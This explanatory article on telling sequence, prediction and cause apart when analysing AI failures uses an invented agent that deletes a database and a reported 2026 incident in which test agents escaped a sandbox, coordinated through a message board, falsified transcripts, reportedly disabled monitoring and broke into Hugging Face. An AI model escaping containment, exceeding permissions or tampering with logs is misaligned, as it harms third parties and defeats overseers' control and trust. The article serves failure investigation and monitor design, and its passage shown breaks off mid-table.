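# Warning signs before AI failures: telling sequence, prediction and cause apart in retrospective analysis

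## Three different claims: it came before, it predicted, it caused

Retrospective analysis of AI failures means searching the records of a failed system for earlier events that could have given warning. The records may be the text of one answer, the logged steps of an agent (a language model that acts through software tools), or the measurements that engineers collect while they train a model. Older industries have done similar work for decades. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), from the US National Academy of Engineering, reports that people commonly find prior indicators, missed signals and dismissed alerts after catastrophes. Its examples include the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Concorde crash. It also describes hindsight bias, the tendency after an accident to believe that anyone who observed the system beforehand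 should have thought the accident highly likely.

In an invented case, a company had a coding agent tidy up its test data every night. Each execution of the agent on this task is a *run*. Forty minutes into one run, the share of tool calls that returned an error climbed from 2 to 25 percent, and eleven minutes later the agent deleted the customer database. The *onset* of a failure is the moment it begins, which the investigator has to fix by a stated rule. Here it was the moment the deletion command executed. A *monitor* is any rule, model or person that reads the system's behaviour and can raise an *alarm*, a signal at a definite time that a failure may be coming. The company had no monitor, but one that counted tool errors would have raised an alarm before the onset.

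The investigator can conclude from the log of that one night that those errors came before the deletion, but not that they predicted it or caused it.

### Sequence

Temporal precedence means that one event happened before another. To show it, an investigator needs two trustworthy timestamps and a rule for when the failure began, and the choice of rule can change the order. Suppose the agent had written down a plan to wipe the database five minutes before the errors climbed. If the failure began with the first written plan, the errors came after it began. Coarse timestamps can also hide the order. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, noted that when one series affects another after one time unit, recording both only every two units can make the effect look instantaneous.

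Even if one event always comes before another, that is weak evidence that it caused the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) borrows an example of salt that a sorcerer has hexed. The salt always dissolves in water, but the hex has nothing to do with it. Every run that ended in a deletion began with the agent opening its task file, but opening the file doesn't help predict a deletion because every run that ended well began the same way.

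### Prediction

A predictive link exists when knowing about the precursor changes the probability of a later failure. For a warning sign the change is upward:

P(failure | precursor) > P(failure)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the probability of failure among runs in which the precursor occurred. The right side is the *base rate*, the share of all comparable runs that end in the failure. The comparison has to hold in cases other than the ones that suggested the pattern.

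Say the company has logs of 1,000 other nightly runs, of which 19 ended in a deletion, a base rate of 1.9 percent. A burst of tool errors occurred in 180 runs, and 9 of those, or 5 percent, ended in a deletion. Of the 820 runs without a burst, 10 did, or 1.2 percent. Bursts therefore predict deletions in these logs. The 5 percent can be compared with either the base rate or the 1.2 percent, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, the rate in runs with a burst exceeds one exactly when it exceeds the other.

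An investigator who looked only at the 19 failed runs would find a burst in 9 of them, or 47 percent. This is the probability of a burst given a deletion, which the investigator might mistake for the strength of the warning. The more useful figure is the probability of a deletion given a burst, and calculating it requires also counting the bursts in the 981 runs in which nothing went wrong.

Incident reports rarely supply true rates. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, warned that self-reported events cannot yield them, because what people report depends on the reporting system. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where he ran patient safety, close calls made up 0.05 percent of reports under the old system and 95 percent under a new one that emphasised them. That shift is not evidence that close calls became that much more common.

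### Cause

A causal link exists when changing the precursor, with everything that precedes it held as it was, would change the probability of the failure. For a precursor that makes failure more likely:

P(failure | do(precursor)) > P(failure | do(no precursor))

The new symbol, do( ), comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality and marks an intervention. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as clamping a variable to a chosen value, which cuts the variable off from whatever normally determines it. The left side is the probability of failure if someone forced the precursor to occur in every run, and the right side is the probability if someone prevented it in every run. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses sailors to show how this differs from ordinary conditioning. Conditioning looks at the health of the sailors who happened to eat fruit,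 while an intervention looks at the health of the whole crew when every sailor has to eat it. The sailors who happened to eat fruit may already have differed from their shipmates in rank or rations.

A causal claim requires an experiment, or observational data plus assumptions strong enough to replace one. Engineers could run such an experiment on the agent by injecting tool errors into some runs and not others.

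A claim about a single night needs even more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates general causation ("smoking causes lung cancer") from actual causation (one person's smoking caused her cancer). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) puts questions about actual causation on the top rung of a three-step ladder, above seeing and doing. Its example is whether the aspirin stopped a headache. Suppose bursts raised the deletion rate from 1 to 5 percent and never prevented a deletion. Then about one in five of the deletions that follow a burst would have happened anyway, and we can't tell which ones from the general finding.

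### A symptom that predicts, a cause that does not

Two explanations fit the invented log. In one, the agent gets repeated errors, decides that the database is corrupt, and deletes it to rebuild from a clean copy. In the other, someone launched the run with the production configuration file instead of the test one. The agent's calls fail because the production tables have a different layout, and its routine clean-up step deletes real data. In this case the wrong file caused both the errors and the deletion. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder.

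If the second story is true, the 1,000 runs might divide like this:

| Configuration | Tool-error burst | Runs | Deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | Yes | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Wrong file | No | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Right file | Yes | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Right file | No | 800 | 8 | 1% |

The totals match the earlier ones, so bursts still predict deletions, with a rate of 5 percent after a burst against 1.9 percent overall. But once the investigator knows which file a run used, knowing whether there was a burst doesn't improve the prediction. In philosophical terms, the file "screens off" the burst from the deletion. Forcing a burst in every run would leave the files as they were, so 100 runs would still have a 10 percent chance of deletion and 900 a 1 percent chance, which makes 19 deletions. Preventing every burst would also give 19. Both of the do( ) probabilities therefore equal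 1.9 percent, and the causal inequality fails. The standard example in the philosophical literature is a barometer, whose mercury drops before a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both the drop and the storm.

A cause can also fail to predict its effect. The agent's permission to delete the customer database was clearly a cause of the deletion, because without it the probability of deletion would have been zero. But all 1,000 runs had the permission, so the probability of deletion given the permission is the same as the base rate.

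In a similar case, insulating foam that broke off the external tank and pierced the left wing appears to have directly caused the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. According to the National Academy of Engineering, detached foam had struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable imagery, or 82 percent. Even if every loss of a shuttle followed a foam strike, a mission with a strike would be at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2, times as likely to end in a loss as the average mission. An alarm for foam strikes would have gone off on about four missions in five. The accident board found that as strikes kept occurring without disaster, NASA's engineers and managers wrongly came to regard them as unlikely to endanger the shuttle, or as an acceptable risk.

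### Granger's test

The best-known statistical test that joins sequence to prediction carries the word "causality" in its name, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Clive Granger, an economist, published it in 1969. He built it on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past, and he defined cause by forecasting: X causes Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. (Granger's own letters run the other way round.)

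Let Y be the number of destructive commands the agent issues per minute and X the number of tool errors per minute. The method needs quantities that vary over time, so a deletion that happens once will not serve as Y. In the usual linear version the analyst fits two models:

Model 1: Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_Q Y(t−Q) + noise

Model 2: Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_Q Y(t−Q) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_Q X(t−Q) + noise

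Here t is the current minute, Q is the number of past minutes the models use, the a's and b's are weights the analyst estimates from the data, and the noise is what the model leaves unexplained. If Model 2 fits better than Model 1 by more than chance would explain, the analyst concludes that X "Granger-causes" Y. Model 1 provides a baseline that uses only Y's own history, because an agent that has begun issuing destructive commands may well continue. Without that history, an error count that merely rose alongside the commands would seem to help predict them.

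Passing the test shows incremental prediction, meaning that X carries information about Y's future that Y's past does not. It does not show that changing X would change Y. Granger himself recognized the main problem. His ideal definition compared forecasts that use all the information in the universe with forecasts that lack only the series in question. Nobody can make that comparison, so in practice the test uses a few chosen series. If an omitted series drives both X and Y, he wrote, "spurious causality" may appear. A wrong configuration file that produces errors early in the run and destructive commands later would be a common cause of this kind. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, a memoir of their colleague, add that including more variables can reverse the result in either direction.

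More data of the same kind will not settle whether a predictor is also a cause. Butler and colleagues point out that different underlying processes can produce identical probability distributions, and the Granger test uses only the distribution. They also construct a pair of equations in which X drives Y and Y has no effect on X, yet X can be calculated from two successive values of Y. An analyst who relied on predictive power would wrongly conclude that Y causes X. Granger excluded series with no random component from his theory, so the example is slightly unfair to him, but it is a useful warning to anyone who applies the test to a deterministic system. Predictive and causal conclusions can coincide under extra assumptions, above all that no hidden factor drives both series. Without those assumptions, as *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) states, Granger causality is not causality "in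 the interventionist or counterfactual sense".

Whether a Granger test shows even prediction depends largely on how the analyst runs it. Granger meant it as a real forecasting exercise on data that had not been used to fit the models, and according to Hendry and Teräsvirta he was disappointed that most users ran it on the fitting data. In their study of advertising and consumption, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argued that out-of-sample forecasts give the best information on such questions. An investigator who fits both models to the log of the failed run, and reports from that log that errors Granger-caused destructive commands, has not yet shown even that the errors predicted the commands.

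### What engineers mean by a precursor

Safety engineers use the word "precursor" for all three relations, sometimes within one volume. The National Academy of Engineering committee deliberately defined the term broadly, as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". "Precede" describes sequence, while "lead up to" suggests cause, and the committee's loose description of precursors as the "building blocks" of accidents suggests it more strongly. The project's proposal had defined precursors more narrowly, as "events in the accident chain", according to the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), which acknowledges that participants used the term in many different ways.

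Corcoran's chapter in the same volume, *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), compares three more definitions of a precursor. The workshop's definition, an event that must occur for the accident to occur in a given scenario, is plainly causal. A dictionary definition, something that precedes another thing and indicates its approach, is predictive, and a barometer reading would satisfy it. Corcoran's own definition is a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. He writes the accident almost as a sum of the precursor and any factors that make matters worse, minus any factors that would have contained them. Hot gas had leaked past the O-ring seals on shuttle launches before Challenger, and he argues that any of those launches would have ended in an explosion if the morning had been cold enough.

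For AI failures, it is safer to define a precursor neutrally, as an event or measurement that someone recorded before a failure and proposes as a sign of it. The word then claims neither prediction nor cause. The engineering definitions come from fields where investigators often knew the physical mechanism. With a language model they usually don't, so requiring a precursor to be part of the accident chain would assume a causal link that they have yet to establish.

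### Which claim a decision needs

A precursor only has to predict a failure to be useful as an alarm, just as sailors can rely on a barometer even though it doesn't affect the weather. Removing the precursor to prevent the failure makes sense only if it is a cause. Corcoran makes this point about engineering in general when he writes that corrective action has to interrupt the chains of causation. Knowing only that the precursor came first doesn't justify using it as an alarm or removing it. Sequence can still rule out a candidate, because an event that came after the failure began can't have predicted or caused it.

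In the second story about the agent, the wrong file causes the damage. The base rate is 1.9 percent.

| Event | Deletion rate in runs with the event | Deletion rate if engineers removed the event | Value as an alarm | Value as a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of tool errors | 5% | 1.9% | Moderate | None |
| Wrong configuration file | 10% | 1% | Higher, and available from the start of the run | Roughly halves deletions |
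| Permission to delete the database | 1.9% | 0% | None | Complete |

An engineer who thought the burst of errors caused the deletions might add software that retries failed calls until they succeed. This would remove the errors from the log, and with them the company's only warning, but the agent would still delete databases as often as before.

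## Reconstructing what was known, and when

An investigator needs reliable dates to show even that one event came before another, and usually has to reconstruct them from the failed AI system's records. The investigator first defines the failure and determines when it began, then lists every candidate sign with three dates. The *event date* is when the sign occurred, the *log date* is when it entered a record or set off an alert, and the *awareness date* is when someone able to act learned of it. The investigator also notes what people did in response to each sign, and keeps signs that led to nothing on the list.

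The dates when an event happened, when it was logged and when someone first read the log entry can be weeks apart. An event may be logged well before a failure, but if nobody read the entry until afterward, it couldn't have helped anyone prevent the failure.

The company that built or ran the system holds most of the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools to test ideas about what caused an incident. Public incident databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and an agent's written reasoning can be sensitive.

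### Fixing the onset first

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the open internet. But they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted for that purpose, and they used it to exchange messages and escape the sandbox. The most detailed timeline is in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

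When the incident began depends on which event counts as the failure. The agents were using Artifactory to escape the sandbox by May 26, and they broke into Hugging Face on July 11. The break-in can be dated from 04:38 UTC, when a Hugging Face production server first returned internal data to an agent, or from 16:07, when an agent first ran its own command on one. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May was the failure itself if the failure is the sandbox escape, and a possible warning if it is the break-in. Here the failure is the break-in, and its onset is 04:38 UTC on July 11.

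Investigators should decide when the failure began before they search for warning signs. If they have already found a striking event in May, they will be tempted to choose an onset date that makes it count as a warning.

### The calendar

OpenAI's report yields the following dates, all in 2026.

| Event | Event date | Alert | Who at OpenAI learned of it, and when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
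| An agent in a training run tried to get round its network restrictions and left a file in Artifactory | May 8 | None reported | Not stated | None reported |
| Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory and reached the internet | Messages from May 12, internet by May 26 | None reported | An internal team, around May 26 | None reported |
| In an unrelated workload, agents reached the internet by another route and used exposed Hugging Face credentials | May 26 | None reported | Not stated | None reported |
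| Agents took administrator control of Artifactory | June 26 | July 5, after an outage | Incident responders, July 5 | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked known routes on July 5 and 6 |
| Agents scanned the internal network | By June 27 | June 27 | On-call staff, after the alert | Investigated, and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | July 7 | – | – | – |
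| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | None reported at the time | Investigators, July 20 | Told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
| Agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | July 19 | July 19 | Incident responders, July 19 | Began stopping ExploitGym that day |

The two entries for late June show why the dates need separate columns. Agents had taken administrator control a day before the network-scanning alert, but responders discovered this only on July 5. An investigator who assumes the on-call staff knew about the takeover would be judging their June 27 decision on evidence they didn't have.

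Some people in an organization may also know about a warning sign while others don't. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using the message board and gaining disallowed internet access at about that time. On June 27, responders traced the network scanning to agents using the message board. That is the earliest date on which OpenAI's account shows staff considering whether to stop an evaluation. Yet when Artifactory failed in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know about the board or its significance.

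The record should include the responses because they affect later events. After the repairs of July 5 and 6, three early attempts by agents to reach outside addresses failed. By July 8 agents were on the internet again, and the escape that led to the break-in used a separate, previously unknown weakness. If the repairs had held, the record might contain no failure after the July 5 alert, and an analyst who left out the repairs could have mistaken the alert for a false alarm.

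OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity of May 26 is connected to the July incident, although both involved the same outside company, the same kind of exposed credentials and an unauthorised route to the internet. Those similarities make it the entry an investigator would most want to count as a step towards the break-in. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out a connection, but counting the entry that way would require evidence of one. Deleting it would be just as misleading, because a list of only the connected events would make agents' use of Hugging Face credentials look like a surer sign of an attack than it was. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its staff investigated and closed in those months, so the calendar probably contains far fewer false leads than the staff faced.

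### Dates that move

The date given for the start of the incident moved earlier as people searched further back. In July, The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relayed a Reuters timeline that put the first escape attempts at about July 9. The timeline OpenAI presented in early August, discussed in Willison (2026), starts with a training run on May 7. The narrative in OpenAI's later report opens with May 8, but the table of events at the end lists a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on April 20. An investigator who calls something the "first sign" should also state how far back the search went.

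Other reported signs lack a usable date. The Decoder, again citing Reuters, describes notes in which an agent left instructions for bypassing internal restrictions, and earlier tests in which models reportedly shut down monitoring systems. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. According to the summary, two employees emailed top executives months beforehand because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible. If the account is right, the emails reached people with the power to act, whereas OpenAI doesn't show that such people knew at the time about anything its agents did in May. But the emails warned of weak monitoring in general, so they would not have given staff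 a particular run to stop.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research independently checked part of the story, spending six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tests, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

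The team's work is good evidence about the break-in but much weaker evidence about the warnings. OpenAI set the scope at June 26 to July 13, which excluded the training incidents in May, and almost every transcript the team read dated from July 7 or later. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of what its internal team noticed in late May.

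Where the two accounts overlap, they give different times for the start of the July message board. OpenAI gives 16:01 UTC on July 8 for the first message after it rebuilt Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board that evening, but add that agents had set up a different, less important board about five hours earlier. OpenAI's entry probably refers to that earlier board. Without this detail, an analyst merging the two timelines might have treated one of the times as an error.

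Logs can be wrong. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct some of their timestamps and warn of small errors. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, so the recorded command wasn't always the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but it may be referring to different runs or different logs. In either case, records that the agent couldn't alter are better evidence.

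### Hindsight and blinded review

On June 27 the on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were scanning the network and had improvised a message board. Readers who know what happened on July 11 will find it hard to understand why the staff let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't say which signals, or that an earlier response would have stopped the break-in. The Next Web reported this under the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but prevention is a causal claim that needs separate evidence.

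In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of its probability. Participants read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group received only the passage. Four other groups also read that one of these outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group. On average, the group with only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 34 percent, and the group told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21 and 38 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without it, and their estimates were still inflated.

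Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the passage seemed relevant to participants. This is a serious problem for anyone compiling a list of warning signs, because they have to choose which log entries look relevant.

Since asking people to disregard the ending doesn't work well, the better remedy is to keep it from them. Fischhoff's group without an outcome shows what such a *blinded* reviewer would say. For the June 27 alert, an investigator could proceed like this:

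1. Copy everything the on-call staff had in front of them when they made the decision, and nothing later. A fixed rule should select the material, because a person who knows the outcome may pick the most alarming parts.
2. Remove names and dates that would identify the incident.
3. Mix the file with files from other alerts in similar evaluations, most of which ended harmlessly.
4. Ask security engineers who don't know which file is which to estimate the chance of an outside break-in within two weeks, and to say whether they would stop the evaluation.
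5. Give the same file to a second group that does know the outcome, and compare.

If most blinded reviewers would have stopped the evaluation, the criticism of the on-call staff doesn't depend on hindsight, but it probably does if only the informed reviewers would have stopped it. The harmless files matter because reviewers who receive a single file will guess that it ended badly. A famous case is harder to disguise. Many security engineers have read about agents with a message board, and removing the board from the file would remove part of what the staff knew.

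Blinding corrects the judgement of a decision. It can't recover a sign that nobody logged, and it doesn't make the sign a good predictor.

### When the record date replaces the start date

Dating errors can also distort a study of many incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies had told investors about a type of AI risk before an incident of that type occurred. They matched 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They had the date the harm began for 1,036 incidents, and for the other 865 they used the date under which a public database lists the incident. Using these dates, they found that companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 852 cases (44.8 percent).

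Dating an incident by when it was recorded, rather than when it began, can make a late disclosure look like an early one. If a chatbot began giving harmful advice in January, its maker added that risk to a filing in February, and a database listed the incident in March, an analyst using the March date would mistake the filing for an advance warning, although the harm had begun a month before it.

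This kind of error doesn't average out. Databases normally list a harm after it has begun, so if the record date is used, a filing made in between can be counted as coming before the harm. The 865 incidents with only a record date may contain the same error, but there is no way to detect it. Allmendinger and colleagues report that their overall results hold under either date, and half of all the incidents had no matching disclosure before or after. A study of how often companies gave a warning would be more vulnerable to this error.

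The same error could occur in recording the Hugging Face incident. The break-in ended on July 13, the alert came on July 19, and OpenAI made its role public on July 21. If a database dated the incident July 21, the alert would look like a warning two days ahead, even though it came six days after the break-in ended.

### Language models as investigators

Investigators now give much of this reading to language models. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Language models have a known weakness in working out the order of events.

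*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) tested six open-source language models on *root-cause analysis*, the search for the original fault behind a failure, in 48,000 runs. The models received alerts from two cloud software systems and a map of how each system's parts depended on each other, and had to propose three explanations for each fault. Even the best model named both the right component and the right type of fault among its three guesses only 36 percent of the time on the easier system and 9 percent on the harder one.

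The researchers also sorted the models' reasoning errors into 16 kinds and used GPT-5 to look for them in 3,073 traces. One kind was "temporal misordering", in which a model infers a causal direction that contradicts the order of events, such as by naming a cause that came after its effect. It belonged to the group of errors with the highest average prevalence, along with invented evidence, insufficient evidence and unsupported causal claims. Riddell and colleagues give no separate rate for it in their discussion. The count may be inflated because models had to give three explanations even when they were confident in only one. The models are also older and smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so the finding shows that the error occurs but is weak evidence of how often current models make it.

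One proposed remedy includes an automatic check that could reject any explanation whose cause has a later timestamp than its effect. The check should use the time when each event happened rather than when it was logged. If one component logs events ten minutes late, a program that compares logging times may reject the true cause.

A model can put events in the right order and still mislead readers about how early a warning was available. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed conversation or agent run was to the failure. Across five datasets, only 4.7 to 11.3 percent of turns received a high average rating, and the first such turn came, on average, 59 to 84 percent of the way through. These ratings don't establish that a monitor could have raised an alarm at that point.

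The ratings don't support that, because a judge that has read the whole run has information no monitor could have had. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the turns, T is the last turn and Y is the outcome, then at turn t:

Retrospective rating: r(t) = f(h₁, …, h_t, …, h_T, Y)

Online warning: w(t) = g(h₁, …, h_t)

Suppose an agent picks up the wrong object at turn 12 and fails at turn 30 because it is still carrying that object. A judge who has seen turn 30 will rate turn 12 as highly relevant. But the choice may have looked harmless at turn 12, and many agents that made it may have put the object back and succeeded. The judges rated only failed runs, so their ratings can't show how common such recoveries are. A monitor also can't determine that an ongoing run is 60 percent complete, because the run's final length isn't yet known.

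Baidya and colleagues call the ratings retrospective and build a separate monitor that estimates the risk of failure from the turns so far. To test fairly whether a retrospective judge can give early warning, an investigator would show it each run only up to turn t, hide the outcome, and include runs that succeeded. The June 27 reviewers need the same blinding.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, in which AI systems read agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its report doesn't say whether the monitor was given only what agents had written by the time of the alert, or how many harmless runs would also have triggered one.

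## Calculating lead time and choosing a warning window

*Lead time* is the onset of the failure minus the time of the alarm, so it is negative if the failure had already begun when the alarm went off. For example, OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In the invented case of the coding agent, an alarm at minute 40, when the tool errors climbed, would have come 11 minutes before the deletion at minute 51.

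Whether 11 minutes is enough depends on who has to respond. *Usable lead time* is the time from when a responder could have known of the signal until the onset, minus the time the responder needs to act. If an engineer sees the alarm after 3 minutes and needs another 15 to find the run and stop it, the usable lead time is 11 − 3 − 15 = −7 minutes, which is too late to save the database. A program that stops the run within a second of the alarm has almost the full 11 minutes.

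### Data window, prediction period and warning window

Salfner, Lenk and Malek's *A Survey of Online Failure Prediction Methods* (2010), a review of ways to predict failures in running computer systems, sets out the times involved in any prediction. At the present moment t, a monitor looks back over a *data window* of length Δd, which holds the measurements it uses. It then predicts whether a failure will occur during a *prediction period* of length Δp. That period starts some way in the future, and the gap before it, Δl, is the lead time the monitor promises. The prediction is correct if

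t + Δl ≤ onset ≤ t + Δl + Δp

The promised lead time also has to exceed the minimal warning time, which is how long it takes to do something about the failure.

Suppose a monitor on the coding agent counts tool errors over the past 5 minutes and predicts whether a deletion will happen between 2 and 22 minutes from now. Then Δd is 5 minutes, Δl is 2 and Δp is 20. An alarm at minute 40 covers minutes 42 to 62. The deletion happens at minute 51, so the alarm is correct.

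An investigator knows the onset and has to work backwards from it. Rearranging the condition gives the *warning window*, the stretch before the onset in which an alarm counts as a correct warning:

onset − Δl − Δp ≤ t ≤ onset − Δl

For the deletion at minute 51, the window runs from minute 29 to minute 49. An alarm at minute 50 comes before the deletion but too late to help, and one at minute 10 counts as a false alarm even though a deletion follows.

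The survey notes that a longer prediction period makes a prediction more likely to be correct but less useful, because it is less clear when to expect the failure. For example, a monitor that predicts a deletion "at some point this year" will often be right.

### Lead times in the July incident

The calendar of the Hugging Face incident lists three times when OpenAI's staff are known to have learned of something before the break-in. The lead time for each, in calendar days, depends on which event counts as the onset. The onset chosen earlier was the break-in on July 11. An investigator more concerned with agents escaping onto the internet might choose July 8, by which time the agents were back online after the repairs.

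| Signal | Date | Lead time to July 11 | Lead time to July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team saw agents reaching the internet | About May 26 | 46 days | 43 days |
| Alert for network scanning | June 27 | 14 days | 11 days |
| Alert after the Artifactory outage | July 5 | 6 days | 3 days |

Moving the onset by three days hardly changes the lead time of the May signal but halves that of the July 5 alert. The investigator therefore has to justify the onset more carefully when the lead time is shorter.

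To get usable lead times, the investigator has to subtract the time a response would have taken, which can be roughly estimated from the calendar. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym test on July 19, the same day as the alert, so a decision on June 27 to stop testing could probably have taken effect within a day. That leaves about 13 of the 14 days. The repairs after the July 5 alert took until July 6, which leaves four or five of the six days. OpenAI's "more than a day" would be enough to stop a test but might be too short for repairs like those.

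Usable lead time measures only the opportunity to act. The July repairs were finished with days to spare but did not contain the agents.

The 46 days are harder to interpret because OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the people who noticed the agents in May could have stopped them. If the internal team could have stopped the tests, the usable lead time from the May sighting was more than six weeks. If only the leaders responsible for handling incidents could have, it was less than six days, because they still didn't know about the message board in early July.

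The file that an agent left in Artifactory on May 8 appeared 64 days before the break-in, but OpenAI doesn't say when anyone noticed it. If nobody noticed it before the break-in, it gave no usable lead time. If investigators found it only after July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the people who could act learned of it at least nine days too late.

An investigator could object that someone might have found the file by looking. In that case, 64 days is the lead time OpenAI might have had if it had built a monitor to search Artifactory for files left by agents. To find out whether that monitor would have been useful, the investigator would have to run it on other weeks and other projects too. Otherwise, the investigator can lengthen the lead time just by searching harder for earlier files. Counting the file that agents wrote on April 20 would increase it to 82 days, even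 though nobody had any earlier warning.

### How a wide window produces hits by chance

By searching far enough back, an investigator can find an alert before almost any failure. Suppose a company's security system raises alerts at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and that they have nothing to do with failures. Divide a window of W days into many short slices of length s. The chance of no alert in one slice is about 1 − λs. Multiplying this over all W/s slices gives a chance of about exp(−λW) that the whole window contains no alert. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore

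P(at least one alert) = 1 − exp(−λW)

At two alerts a month, λ is 2/30 per day, and the width of the window makes an enormous difference:

| Width of window | Failures preceded by an alert through chance alone |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 6% |
| 7 days | 37% |
| 30 days | 86% |
| 60 days | 98% |

Say the investigator has records of ten failures and finds an alert in the window before nine of them. Random alerts would do at least that well about 60 percent of the time with a 30-day window, but only about once in a thousand tries with a 7-day window. Either result could be reported as "nine out of ten failures were preceded by an alert", but only the 7-day result is evidence that the alerts predict failures.

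The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate. Real alerts tend to cluster because one fault can set off several, and this makes a window less likely to contain an alert by chance than under the formula's assumptions, for the same average rate. An investigator with a complete log can instead place windows of the chosen width at random dates and count how many contain an alert.

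In the July incident, a 7-day window would include only the July 5 alert, and a 30-day window would add the one on June 27. A window would have to be at least 46 days long to include the May 26 sighting. If alerts occurred at random, averaging two a month, a window that long would contain at least one 95 percent of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the real figure without knowing how many alerts its staff received.

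The near edge of the window should be the time needed to act, since a later alarm is no help. The far edge is more a matter of judgement, and can be based on how long the suspected process takes or how long people would realistically stay on guard after an alarm. A window of 20 minutes might suit a coding agent whose runs last an hour, while several weeks could be reasonable for a weakness in a network. The investigator should fix the width before looking at when the alerts occurred, and should also report the result for a few other widths, because a pattern that appears only at 46 days is probably a product of choosing that width.

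### Testing alarms against the onset

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) present PREWARN, a test for language model monitors that includes a comparison with random alarms. It works for any failure that begins at an identifiable token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step). They tried it on answers in which a model repeats itself in a loop until it reaches its length limit of 4,096 tokens. If a monitor warned before the loop began, software could stop the answer or restart it.

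The researchers collected ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three fairly small models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. On the main test set, between 3 and 9 percent of the answers looped. They defined the onset as the first token of the first loop, had a language model mark it, and then had people check the marks in the test data. The protocol has three steps:

1. Set the monitor's threshold on one set of answers. The threshold should be as low as possible while no more than a chosen share of healthy answers, usually 5 percent, raises an alarm.
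2. Run the monitor with that threshold on a different set of answers, and record which tokens it flags and where the first alarm falls in each answer.
3. Compare the alarms with the onset, and count separately those that came before it and those that came after.

For harmful content, where a missed failure may be worse than a false alarm, De Negri and colleagues suggest that the error limit in the first step apply instead to the share of failures missed.

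Most of their monitors were *linear probes*, which take a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at each token and turn it into a risk score. For comparison they calculated what random alarms would achieve. A random alarm flags every token with the same small probability q, set so that its expected false-alarm rate matches the limit:

average over healthy answers of [1 − (1 − q)^T] = 5%

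T is the length of the answer in tokens. For small q, (1 − q)^T is very close to exp(−qT), so this is the same formula as for random alerts in a window, with the answer as the window.

The basic probes, which leave the model itself unchanged, gave these results at a 5 percent limit:

| Model | Loops that raised an alarm | Share of those with the first alarm before the onset | The same share for random alarms | Median lead time |
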